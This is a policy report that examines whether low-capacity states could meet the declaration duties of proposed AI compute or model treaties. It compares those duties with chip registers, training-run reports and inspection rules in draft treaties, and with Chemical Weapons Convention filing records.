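# Whether low-capacity states can meet the reporting duties of an AI compute or model treaty

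## What a reporting duty asks of a government

An AI compute or model treaty is a proposed international agreement in which states would accept limits on AI chips, on the training of AI systems, or on the finished systems. It would probably oblige each government to declare the chips, data centres, training runs or models within its borders. In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement to a treaty body of what it holds or does, which others can check. Many governments have few officials to spare for this work, and whether they could do it matters for the treaty's design. Most of the evidence comes from treaties on other subjects that already require reports.

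Even a country with no AI industry may have something to report, because chips are small, valuable and easy to ship. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, warns that smugglers could divert chips before anyone installs them in a secured site, and that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks tied to location. Both routes lead towards places where nobody keeps count of chips or computing capacity. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case controls have to reach small data centres as well as large ones. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic and is not a forecast. If it proves wrong, a treaty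 could concentrate on a few very large sites and ask most small states for little more than a nil return, a report stating that there is nothing to declare.

Engineers build an AI model from data, algorithms and compute (the hardware that does the calculations). Training is the long calculation that creates the model, and inference is its later use. Both usually run on specialised AI chips, which operators install by the hundreds or thousands in data centres, buildings with the necessary power and cooling. A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a treaty could set a threshold above which a duty or a ban applies. Treaty designers favour compute because it is physical and countable, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chip production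 is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

No compute or model treaty is in force as of December 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI, but Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) explains that it rests on general principles and exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses. Detailed texts on compute exist only as proposals, such as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Agreement between the two leading AI powers did not look close in autumn 2026. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States opposed global controls, while China was not opposed to oversight within the United Nations. Mills's *Trump-Xi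 Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reported that the two presidents' summit on 25 September produced no binding agreement on AI, only a promise to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way to give notice of incidents.

### From the law to the inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what reporting involves, because its secretariat, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has written model texts for governments to copy. These texts are easier to follow alongside an invented example, a country with one commercial data centre that holds AI chips, a smaller cluster at a university, and possibly some machines in the defence ministry.

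A government first needs a law, because a company that rents out computing power has commercial reasons to keep its hardware and customers private and can decline to answer unless a statute compels it. OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008) lets officials require relevant information from any person or company. Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* covers declarations, a power to seek information, inspectors, and rights of entry and search in one statute. The Australian Government's act (1994) also requires certain facilities to keep records, which is sensible because a power to demand figures is of little use if the operator never recorded them.

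A state with nothing to declare must still legislate. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists seven "initial measures" as the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no declarable production facility. They include legal definitions, controls and reporting on imports and exports, prohibitions, and penalties, which must also apply to the state's nationals abroad. They also include a national authority, the government office that collects the data and deals with the treaty body.

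That office needs to know who holds what, and usually no single ministry has all of that information. The OPCW model decree suggests thirteen members for the board of a national authority: eight ministries, the police, customs, a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association. States can choose other arrangements. In France, the industry minister compiles declarations for most civilian sites, the defence minister compiles those for military sites, and the foreign minister submits them. Portugal placed its secretariat in a scientific research institute. For AI chips, the useful informants would presumably be customs, the electricity supplier (a large data centre needs a large connection), whoever licenses telecommunications, the universities and the armed forces. In the invented country, these bodies may never have had a reason to meet.

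The government must next collect the information, which starts with telling people that they have something to report. The British office gathers information on certain toxic chemicals from companies, universities and other entities, according to its leaflet *CWC UK National Authority*. A university department that bought a rack of chips for climate modelling may not know that an arms control treaty covers it.

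Then somebody has to check the figures. The OPCW framework advises officials to compare information from different sources and to find discrepancies before they submit anything. A declaration of training compute would allow a rough arithmetical test:

training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. A thousand of them, running for thirty days at 40% of full speed, perform about 10^24 operations. If a data centre declares a thousand chips and a month-long run of 10^26 operations, either the figure is wrong or there are undeclared chips. The calculation is easy, but an official has to know that it can be done and understand it well enough to ask where the 40% came from.

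Submitting the declaration is the shortest step, and the OPCW supplies software for it. The secretariat may then write back about a late or incomplete declaration, or about a shipment that exporter and importer have recorded differently, and the person who answers must be able to reconstruct how the office arrived at its numbers. Inspectors may also visit. Under the OPCW model decree, national officials accompany them, help to provide the documents they are entitled to see, and protect confidential data. Smaller tasks include sending in a list of national holidays each year, which the OPCW framework recommends so that inspectors don't plan visits for days when sites are closed.

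A state with little to report has less collection, checking and inspection to do, because that work grows with the number of sites. But the law, the office and the annual deadline are much the same for one data centre as for a hundred. A small state can still save resources by giving the job to an existing department, which the Convention allows. The OPCW accepts that the need for a separate secretariat depends largely on what a state possesses, produces and trades.

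### Five things that "compliance" can mean

People use the word "compliance" to mean that a state submitted a report, that the report was on time, complete or accurate, or that others checked it. A compliance rate therefore means little until one knows which of these it measures. Suppose the invented country owes its declaration by the end of March. It may send nothing, or send the declaration in July. It may send one in March that covers the commercial data centre but omits the university, or one that covers both but gives the wrong number of chips. Or it may send a full and correct declaration that nobody outside the government ever examines.

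Submission is the easiest to measure because a secretariat only has to look at what has arrived, and punctuality only requires checking the date. Judging completeness and accuracy requires knowledge of the country itself. A state can do some of this checking. In India, the national authority is responsible for checking chemical weapons declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to an official explanation of the country's chemical weapons law on the legal database Indian Kanoon. But a state that checks its own figures still needs outside verification, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about AI developers that report on themselves.

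Not all treaties provide for outside checks on what states report. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual reports known as confidence-building measures, which, as Harack and colleagues note, are not meant to be verified. A state can therefore submit every report on time and in full without anyone checking that the contents are accurate. Submission rates may differ between two treaties because the reporting duties differ, so the rates alone are weak evidence of which group of governments is more capable.

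### What low capacity consists of

In this report, a low-capacity state is one whose administration lacks the staff, data, legal powers or money to carry out a duty it accepts. Whether a state counts as low-capacity therefore depends on the duty. A rich microstate may have no official who can tell an AI chip from a gaming card, while a much poorer country with a competent customs service might be able to list every large shipment of AI chips that entered last year.

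Nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offer a fuller list of what capacity includes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) has separate headings for legislation, the designation of an authority, coordination between agencies, staff planning and recruitment, technical resources, financial resources, information management, staff retention and succession planning. The last two address a risk that an assessment at a single point in time would miss. An office of two people can do everything right for three years and then lose both to better-paid jobs. If the passwords, the contacts at the data centre and the reasoning behind last year's figures leave with them, the state has to start again, even though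 its law and budget have not changed. The definition of capacity should therefore include continuity as well as staff, data, legal mandate and money.

A gap in any one of these can stop a government from reporting. Even a well-funded government cannot get data from a company that has no duty to provide it, and a good statute has no effect if nobody in the ministry is assigned to apply it.

Some governments are able to report but unwilling to. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. More training for Iraqi officials would not have helped. The same motive could arise with AI, since armed forces that regard chips as part of their strength will not want outsiders to know where all the chips are. Unwillingness can be hard to distinguish from incapacity because a missing report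 looks the same whatever the cause. Some cases also involve both, as when a government could afford two officials but prefers to spend the money elsewhere. Assistance provides a rough test. A state that starts reporting once it has a model law and a trained official probably lacked capacity, while one that still sends nothing after years of help probably has other reasons.

### Why "we have nothing" is harder to prove

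Most low-capacity states would have few AI chips or none, so their usual declaration would be a nil return, which is the shortest report to write but the hardest to substantiate. Harack and colleagues describe the difficulty as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. It can give a convincing account of what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It can also produce its laws, but it can't show that nobody is secretly breaking them.

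The same paper describes three ways verifiers cope. They start from declared sites and objects, because these are limited in number and an inspector can visit them. They run separate efforts to catch omissions and inconsistencies. Where an activity depends on an input of known, finite quantity, they account for as much of that input as they can, to reduce the amount that could be used in secret.

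A nil return offers no site to visit, which is where checks usually start, so inspectors must rely on the other two methods. Accounting for chips means taking the number ever made and subtracting those that owners have scrapped and those that inspectors have confirmed at declared sites. The remainder is the most that can be in undeclared use. With invented figures, if manufacturers have made 10 million chips, owners have scrapped 200,000 and inspectors have confirmed 9.7 million, then 100,000 are missing. This is a useful limit for the world as a whole, but it does not show which country has the missing chips, and any state that has sent a nil return could have them. Harack and colleagues concede that secret manufacture would also make the count wrong, though they think rough estimates may still be possible because a country's money and skilled people are limited too.

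If a state reports that it has no large data centre, much of the best evidence for that claim is held abroad, in the sales records of chip makers and the export records of other governments. The claim is fairly credible if those records show no significant shipments to the country and its own customs data agree. If exporters do not share their records, the state has little evidence to offer beyond its own statement. Even good records can miss smuggled and resold chips. The IAEA has faced a similar problem with states that have little or no nuclear material. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for those that still use the original form of a simplified agreement.

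Whether a country has "nothing" to report also depends on the treaty. A country with no AI chips may have a company that trains models on rented machines overseas, so its truthful return would be nil for chips but not for models. Definitions can also widen the range of activities covered. *Article II*, which contains the definitions in the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty mentioned above, counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect as "post-training". A start-up that adapts a downloaded model to a local language would be doing that, although a size threshold might well exempt it from reporting. Before signing a nil return, a government therefore has to ask customs, the electricity supplier, the universities and the larger technology firms what they have and what they do. A state that has never asked may be right that it has nothing to report, but neither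 it nor the treaty body has much reason to be sure.

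## What proposed AI treaties would make states report

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft so far, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and monitor the chips they need. An Executive Council, at first consisting of those two countries, would hold most of the power, and a Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Because the draft is strict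 and specific, it shows roughly the most that a government might have to report. The *If Anyone Builds It* text is a sister version with the same chip deadlines.

### Chips

The central duty concerns covered chip clusters, sets of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task. A common type of server holds eight H100s. Two of these in a university basement are exactly at the limit, and adding a third would make them a covered cluster. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes applies to the chips' memory. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, would exceed it, so an official who only counts chips could miss a covered cluster.

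Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate and inventory its clusters and consolidate them in facilities it has declared. By the same date, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must then submit updates at least every 90 days. The draft does not mention nil returns, but since every party owes a register, a state with no clusters would presumably send an empty one four times a year.

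Small clusters are the hardest to find and the kind a low-capacity state is most likely to have. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large sites but not three servers in a basement. Near the 16-chip limit, Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on compulsory reporting by owners, payments to owners who sell or move their chips, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market. A national administration would have to do most of this itself.

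An appendix to the draft has a more lenient timetable. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to find the rest. This contradicts the 120-day deadline in the main text, and negotiators would have to choose between them. The slower timetable would leave few chips unmonitored in the meantime, because a small number of sites hold the vast majority. According to the draft, the small clusters still matter because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

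The 16-chip threshold could also change. The authors think it might have to fall to 8, and the head of the technical body could revise it immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. A government that wrote 16 into its statute would then have to amend the law, so it would do better to refer to the treaty's current figure.

The authors expect owners to move small clusters into larger monitored data centres and keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. This consolidation raises a practical problem for a country whose only cluster is a small one in a university basement. If the country has no larger data centre, the university must presumably either let inspectors monitor the basement or send the chips abroad.

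Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and the technical body would have to approve it before the chips move. For an international shipment, both governments would have to coordinate with that body on routing, custody and receipt. The duty has no minimum size, so read literally it covers one laboratory selling a single used chip to another, even though the same article allows small collections to stay outside declared facilities. A final text would need to set a minimum. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. A country buying its first cluster would have to give notice of the transfer before it had anything to register.

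### Training runs and inspections

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs above 10^23 that further train an existing model. For permitted runs above 10^22, the government must report to the technical body before training starts. The report must include all the training code and data, which officials may examine on site, and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility, and training can't begin without their written approval. They also check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list. The draft sets no time limit for their answer. In the If Anyone Builds It version, 30 days of silence count as approval unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

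The lower threshold is low enough to matter in countries with little or no AI industry. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The shorter run would take about 2,800 chip-hours, which a start-up or a university group could rent. The duty covers every entity within a state's jurisdiction, but officials would get no warning of such a run from the chip register, because the chips would be either too few to declare or in another country. Officials would depend on the developer to know the rule and report the run.

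At declared clusters, states accept continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and the operator's own declarations of use. If these don't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. For suspected undeclared sites, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the government has 24 hours to grant access. A country may face up to 20 of these inspections a year. When another party raises a concern, the government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. This procedure is adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. A two-person office would find these queries harder to plan for than a quarterly register, because they can arrive at any time, including when one of the two is on leave.

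The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members may respond to credible evidence of such work with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A government that discovers an unreported run can report and halt it, and can explain itself through the clarification procedure. But the draft makes no separate provision for a government that missed the run because it lacked the means to detect it.

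### What a state without chips would owe and get

A state without AI chips would still have many duties. It must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and pooling of AI chips so that it notices any new cluster. It needs an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to prohibited topics and can impose penalties, and it must send a representative to the technical body's research division. It must open a reporting channel for whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It must also stop unauthorised exports of chips to non-members. This rule covers AI chips and all others made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. For a small country whose economy depends on re-exporting electronics, enforcing it could be more work than everything else in the treaty.

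The main benefit of membership is access to hardware. Sales of AI chips would carry a presumption of approval for members and of denial for non-members, although non-members could still rent computing power in member countries. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, but no article of the treaty commits anyone to provide them. Most members would pay no dues, because only Executive Council members fund the budget.

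The articles provide no money, training or staff to help governments report. An appendix allows countries to enlist outside help in finding clusters, but it does not specify who would provide it. In the If Anyone Builds It version, however, all parties contribute on a scale derived from the UN's, and voluntary contributions can pay for capacity-building. A low-capacity state could therefore receive help, but it would have no right to it, and its register would be due on the same day as China's.

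The same paper also describes a gradual route to the full agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China, possibly joined by like-minded countries, begin by tracking AI hardware and research and making limited declarations. In the second stage, the two countries exchange annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. They also warn each other before major training runs and releases. Other countries are first asked for information at this stage. They may volunteer, in a standard format, the number of data centres and large models they have above agreed thresholds. Binding limits come later. A count is much easier to produce than a register with serial numbers, and a few years of voluntary counts would show which governments can't produce even a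 count before anyone treats a missing report as a violation.

### Registries and declarations in other proposals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a registry of chip ownership and location among its ways to check compliance. The first duty would fall on chip owners and data-centre operators, who would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where. Every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Because updates would follow sales instead of a quarterly calendar, the regulator in a country where few chips change hands would have little to do after the first entries. Those entries would be the difficult part, since millions of AI chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them.

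Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year. Their estimate assumes strong political will, and they suggest picturing the United States and China checking on each other, so it is weak evidence about a ministry with no one to run the database. They also consider exempting sites with few AI chips, which would help small states most. But like Harack and colleagues, they worry about training runs spread over many modest sites, each with 5,000 chips in their example. They also see an advantage in concentrating chips in fewer countries, because fewer governments would then have to take part. Low-capacity states would avoid most of the reporting because they would not have the chips.

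*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with much larger uses of compute, involving thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speed assumed in the 16-chip example above, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 operations, a thousand times the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. In the paper, a use of chips is "declared" if the user reports it, preferably through technology that protects the confidentiality of models, data and code. Verifiers would check that declared uses were as described and complied with the rules, and that there were no undeclared ones. Few low-capacity states would have a use this large to declare, but the search for undeclared uses would still include them, because verifiers have to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips anywhere.

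The number of states with something to report depends heavily on the compute threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The 16 chips in the earlier example would take under 18 hours to pass the lowest threshold and about 20 years to pass the highest. A university department could have to file several reports a month under one treaty and none under another.

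Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a conditional treaty, which would let developers train models above the threshold if the risk was acceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set the threshold. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report each customer's computing use to a designated authority. Governments would also track hardware through customs data, financial data, and reports of sales and purchases. Under these rules, a country with one commercial data centre would have information to collect even if every customer were foreign.

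### Duties attached to models

The main model-based duty in the conditional treaty is to report the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do, for instance whether it can help with a cyberattack. Above the threshold, safety institutes or other public bodies would evaluate a model during its development, with access to its inner workings, and states would have to pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science and that rewording the prompts can change the results considerably. A government without specialists could do little more with an evaluation than forward it, whereas a customs officer can learn to recognise an AI chip. They cite a recommendation for regional institutes to support states that lack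 their own. A state with no developer above the threshold would not need an institute for reporting. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would carry out the evaluations itself, so a state's ability to evaluate models would hardly matter.

Release notices require less expertise, because the developer knows when it plans to release a model and the government passes this on. In the second stage of the MIRI scenario, the United States and China would give each other such notices before major deployments. A country whose people only use other countries' models has no release to announce.

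A country without any AI developers may well have incidents to report, because AI can cause harm wherever people use it. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to have a duty to report harm caused by AI and citizens to have a channel for reporting it, partly because they expect such reports to build support for a treaty. If a serious incident happened at a bank or hospital, the government would have to learn of it from an organisation that may not realise AI was the cause, and the foreign developer may hold the technical records needed to confirm it. A compute threshold can't determine which incidents must be reported, so the treaty would need to define serious harm.

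A treaty could also, in principle, limit models by a test score instead of by training compute. One conceivable score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test text and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. If the N tokens that actually occur had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

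Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The calculation requires the model's probabilities on a text it did not see in training. The developer can do it, as can an outside evaluator whom the developer allows to run the model and read those probabilities. A government can't work out perplexity from chip counts, electricity bills or customs records. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison needs a common test text and a common unit such as the character. Under a limit based on perplexity, the reporting would fall on the few countries that have leading developers.

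The table lists the duties in these proposals, followed by the hypothetical perplexity limit. Where it gives no deadline, the proposal has none.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who holds the data | Would a state without AI developers have anything to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters (Scher and colleagues) | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or the matching memory limit | 120 days, then at least every 90 days | Owners, data-centre operators, chip sellers | Yes, if a university, company or ministry has a cluster; otherwise presumably an empty register |
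| Notice of chip transfers (Scher and colleagues) | Any planned transfer of AI chips | 14 days before the transfer | Buyers, sellers, customs | Yes, whenever chips enter, leave or change site |
| Training report (Scher and colleagues) | More than 10^22 operations, up to the ban at 10^24 (10^23 for existing models) | Before training starts | The organisation training the model | Possibly, if a university or start-up adapts a model |
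| Chip-use monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | Any declared cluster | Continuous | Operators and inspectors | Only if it has a cluster |
| Access for a challenge inspection (Scher and colleagues) | Executive Council decision | 24 hours | Site owner | No report, but it must open the site |
| Reply to another party's concern (Scher and colleagues) | Notification of the concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | National authority, and whoever runs the site | Yes, if another party raises a concern |
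| Chip ownership and location registry (Scher and Thiergart) | Ownership or sale of AI chips | Update at each sale | Owners and data-centre operators | Yes, if anyone there owns AI chips |
| Declaration of large-scale chip use (Baker and colleagues) | Thousands of chips for several months | None | Data-centre operators and developers | Rarely |
| Cloud customers' computing use (Scholefield and colleagues) | Sale of cloud computing | None | Cloud companies | Only if it has a provider |
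| Evaluation results (Scholefield and colleagues) | Training compute threshold, still to be set | During development, at intervals the institutes approve | Developers and evaluators | No |
| Release notice (Scher and colleagues, second stage) | Deployment above an agreed threshold | Before release | Developers | No |
| Incident report (Scholefield and colleagues) | Harm caused by AI | None | Users, companies, public services, developers abroad | Yes |
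| Perplexity figure (hypothetical) | A treaty limit on the score | None | Developers, and evaluators with access to the model | No |

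## Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members, including almost every low-capacity state. Its requirements are similar to those of a chip register, because governments must report figures from private firms by a fixed date and accept inspections.

### What members have to declare

A new member must submit an initial declaration within 30 days of joining. It covers any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, riot control agents such as tear gas, and the civilian chemical industry. The member must then declare its civilian industry every year, based largely on three lists of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains riskier chemicals that industry uses in limited quantities, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals it makes in bulk. Members also declare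 "other chemical production facilities", which are ordinary plants making organic chemicals. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 4,617 were ordinary plants. Only 24 members had a Schedule 1 facility, and 80 had a declarable facility of any kind.

A government has 90 days from the end of each calendar year to report on that year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The deadline is therefore 31 March, or 30 March in a leap year. Forecasts for the coming year are due by 2 October for Schedule 1 facilities and by 1 November for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. Only about forty states have anything to forecast, and nearly all of them submit their forecasts on time.

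A member must make an annual declaration only if it has declarable activity that year. Otherwise, it can send a nil return, but the Convention does not require one. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty is stricter because it requires a register from every party.

A country without a chemical plant may still have to file, because the declaration includes national totals for trade in scheduled chemicals. Seychelles and Mauritius each filed a single entry for 2024, giving aggregate national data on Schedule 3 chemicals. A small state that imports AI servers but makes none would be in a similar position, and its customs agency would probably hold most of the data it had to report.

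### How many states file on time

The June edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 69 members had declared their 2024 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2025, and 7 more had sent nil returns. By 31 May, 83 members had declared activities, and the OPCW calculated that 83% of them had done so on time. The next year's figures were slightly lower, with 66 declarations and 6 nil returns by 31 March 2026. In May 2025, Tonga, which joined in 2003, was the only member that had yet to submit an initial declaration of its civilian industry.

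The 83% figure overstates punctuality, partly because the OPCW counts a whole declaration as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline. A state may owe several parts, such as plant data for one schedule and trade totals for another. An AI treaty that used the same rule would record a government as on time if it declared its commercial data centre by the deadline and its university cluster months later.

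The on-time rate also depends on the date of the count. The number of punctual states is fixed after the deadline, but the total grows as late declarations arrive, so the rate starts at 100% on the day of the deadline and can only fall. For the 2023 declarations, it would have been 82% at the end of May 2024. By the end of that year it was 77%, or 68 of 88 states, according to the January edition of OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

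| Year of activity | Date of count | Nil returns included? | On time | Total filed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 May 2024 | No | 68 | 83 | 82% |
| 2023 | 31 December 2024 | No | 68 | 88 | 77% |
| 2023 | 31 December 2024 | Yes | 76 | 102 | 75% |
| 2024 | 31 May 2025 | No | 69 | 83 | 83% |
| 2024 | 31 March 2026 | No | 69 | 90 | 77% |

At matching dates, the rates for 2023 and 2024 are almost identical, so the difference between 77% for 2023 and 83% for 2024 does not show an improvement. All these rates leave out states that should have filed and never did. For each of the two years, the OPCW wrote to eight states that had declared activities the year before and then sent nothing. If all eight still had something to declare for 2023 and never filed, the rate for that year would be about 71%.

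### From 1997 to the present

Some governments, including powerful ones, began reporting late. The United States was a member from the start, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the government declared its commercial chemical plants only in 2000. It had plenty of money and officials, but it lacked the legal power to make companies report.

Annual declarations were often late as well. In a November 2007 decision, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states that oversees the treaty's operation, asked all members to meet the deadlines and to explain any expected difficulties as early as possible. It also had the secretariat publicise the requirements at regional meetings. The secretariat now sends every member a reminder each January and reports regularly on who has filed.

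The decision had no visible effect at first. Declarations for 2007 were due four months later, and 47 states were late, one short of the record. An average of 37 states a year filed late for 1999 to 2012. The number then fell to 22 for 2013 and reached a low of 8 for 2018. Declarations for 2019 were due in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and 28 states missed the deadline. The number has since been between 15 and 22. These counts omit states that filed nothing before the end of the following year, so they understate how many missed the deadline. Because the improvement took years to appear, it is hard to credit the 2007 decision alone, and years of reminders, training and new laws may have mattered more. Negotiators of an AI treaty should probably expect many late reports in its first decade, even from states that intend to comply.

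### Who files late

The 14 states that filed declarations for 2024 in April or May 2025 include several with capable administrations. Belgium was one day late, Ireland two, Singapore four and Denmark sixteen. Iraq, like Belgium, was one day late. Only Nigeria, Guatemala, Tunisia and Ecuador were more than a month late.

How late a declaration arrives therefore seems more informative than whether it is late, though it is still an unreliable sign of low capacity. Seven more declarations for 2024 arrived after May, from Bahrain, Azerbaijan, Serbia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Turkmenistan and Kuwait. Kuwait is rich, but its declaration arrived last, on 30 March 2026, almost exactly a year late. At about the same time, Kuwait met the deadline for its 2025 declaration.

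Some states file late at nearly the same time each year. Denmark filed on 15 April 2024 and 16 April 2025, and Singapore on 5 April 2024 and 4 April 2025. These dates suggest domestic timetables that end shortly after the international deadline. Denmark was the only state to warn the OPCW of difficulties before the 2025 deadline. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so in 2026.

Several states with far fewer resources filed their 2024 declarations on time. Mauritius filed in February 2025, and Ethiopia, Kenya, Bangladesh and Seychelles filed in the last days of March. Their declarations were much shorter than Belgium's, which covered all three schedules, but they show that a small administration can meet an annual deadline when it has a modest amount to report. A chip register updated every 90 days would require the same effort at least four times a year.

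### Offices and laws

OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the 193 members, all except Somalia, had a national authority in July 2025. Members have been much slower to put the Convention's rules into national law, as Article VII requires. 130 members, or 67%, had laws covering all the initial measures described earlier. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or not told the OPCW of one. In 2013, 107 members had laws covering all the measures, so the total has grown by about two a year.

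The gaps are largest in Africa, where 25 of 52 members have full legislation, and in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 18 of 33 do. All 23 members of the Eastern European group have full legislation. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino have only partial laws. They are rich but very small, and the OPCW describes their difficulty as a matter of priorities.

The OPCW's explanations for why some states still have no law would apply equally to a law on AI chips. Governments have more urgent business, and an election can bring in ministers who have never heard of the Convention. Ministries fail to agree or coordinate. Officials leave without a record of how far the draft had got. A few countries have nobody qualified to write the law. Of the 27 states without a reported law, 25 say they have a draft, but some drafts have made no progress for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned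 theirs and plan to start again.

Some governments do not know what their own laws contain. The OPCW relies on states to describe their legislation, and in 2025 some described less of it than they had in earlier years. Several corrected their answers when the secretariat asked about the change. The secretariat attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping within governments. States with the largest gaps also respond least often. Only 9 of the 27 states with no reported law answered the secretariat's 2025 request for an update, compared with 136 of all 193 members.

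A state can sometimes file its declaration without an implementing law. Kenya and Libya had not reported any implementing legislation, yet both met the March 2025 deadline. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore have complete laws and missed it. An official can copy trade totals from customs records without such a law. The law matters more for making the declaration complete, because a company with no legal duty to answer may not mention its plant.

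Keeping national laws up to date is a separate task. Members added chemicals to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had the change in their national law, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Some countries' laws refer directly to the Convention's list, while other countries copied the list into a statute or regulation and may have to amend it. A chip threshold copied into national law would cause the same problem whenever the treaty's threshold changed.

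### Help from the OPCW

The OPCW offers assistance at most stages of the work. Its staff help national authorities identify declarable activities, collect the data and prepare the declaration. In 2024 it ran 97 training and support activities of all kinds for 2,765 people. Its lawyers review bills clause by clause and commented on texts from six states in the year to July 2025. It also seeks support from politicians. Three members of parliament from the Marshall Islands travelled to The Hague in July 2025 to discuss a bill that was nearly ready.

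Under a mentoring programme, experienced national authorities exchange visits with those that need support. In the same year, India worked with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. All three mentored countries filed on time in March 2026, but Kenya had also filed on time in the previous two years, and Sri Lanka had missed the 2024 deadline by only two days. Guatemala had filed on time in 2024 but six weeks late in 2025. Three countries are too few to show whether mentoring works, and the programme also aims to improve laws and inspections.

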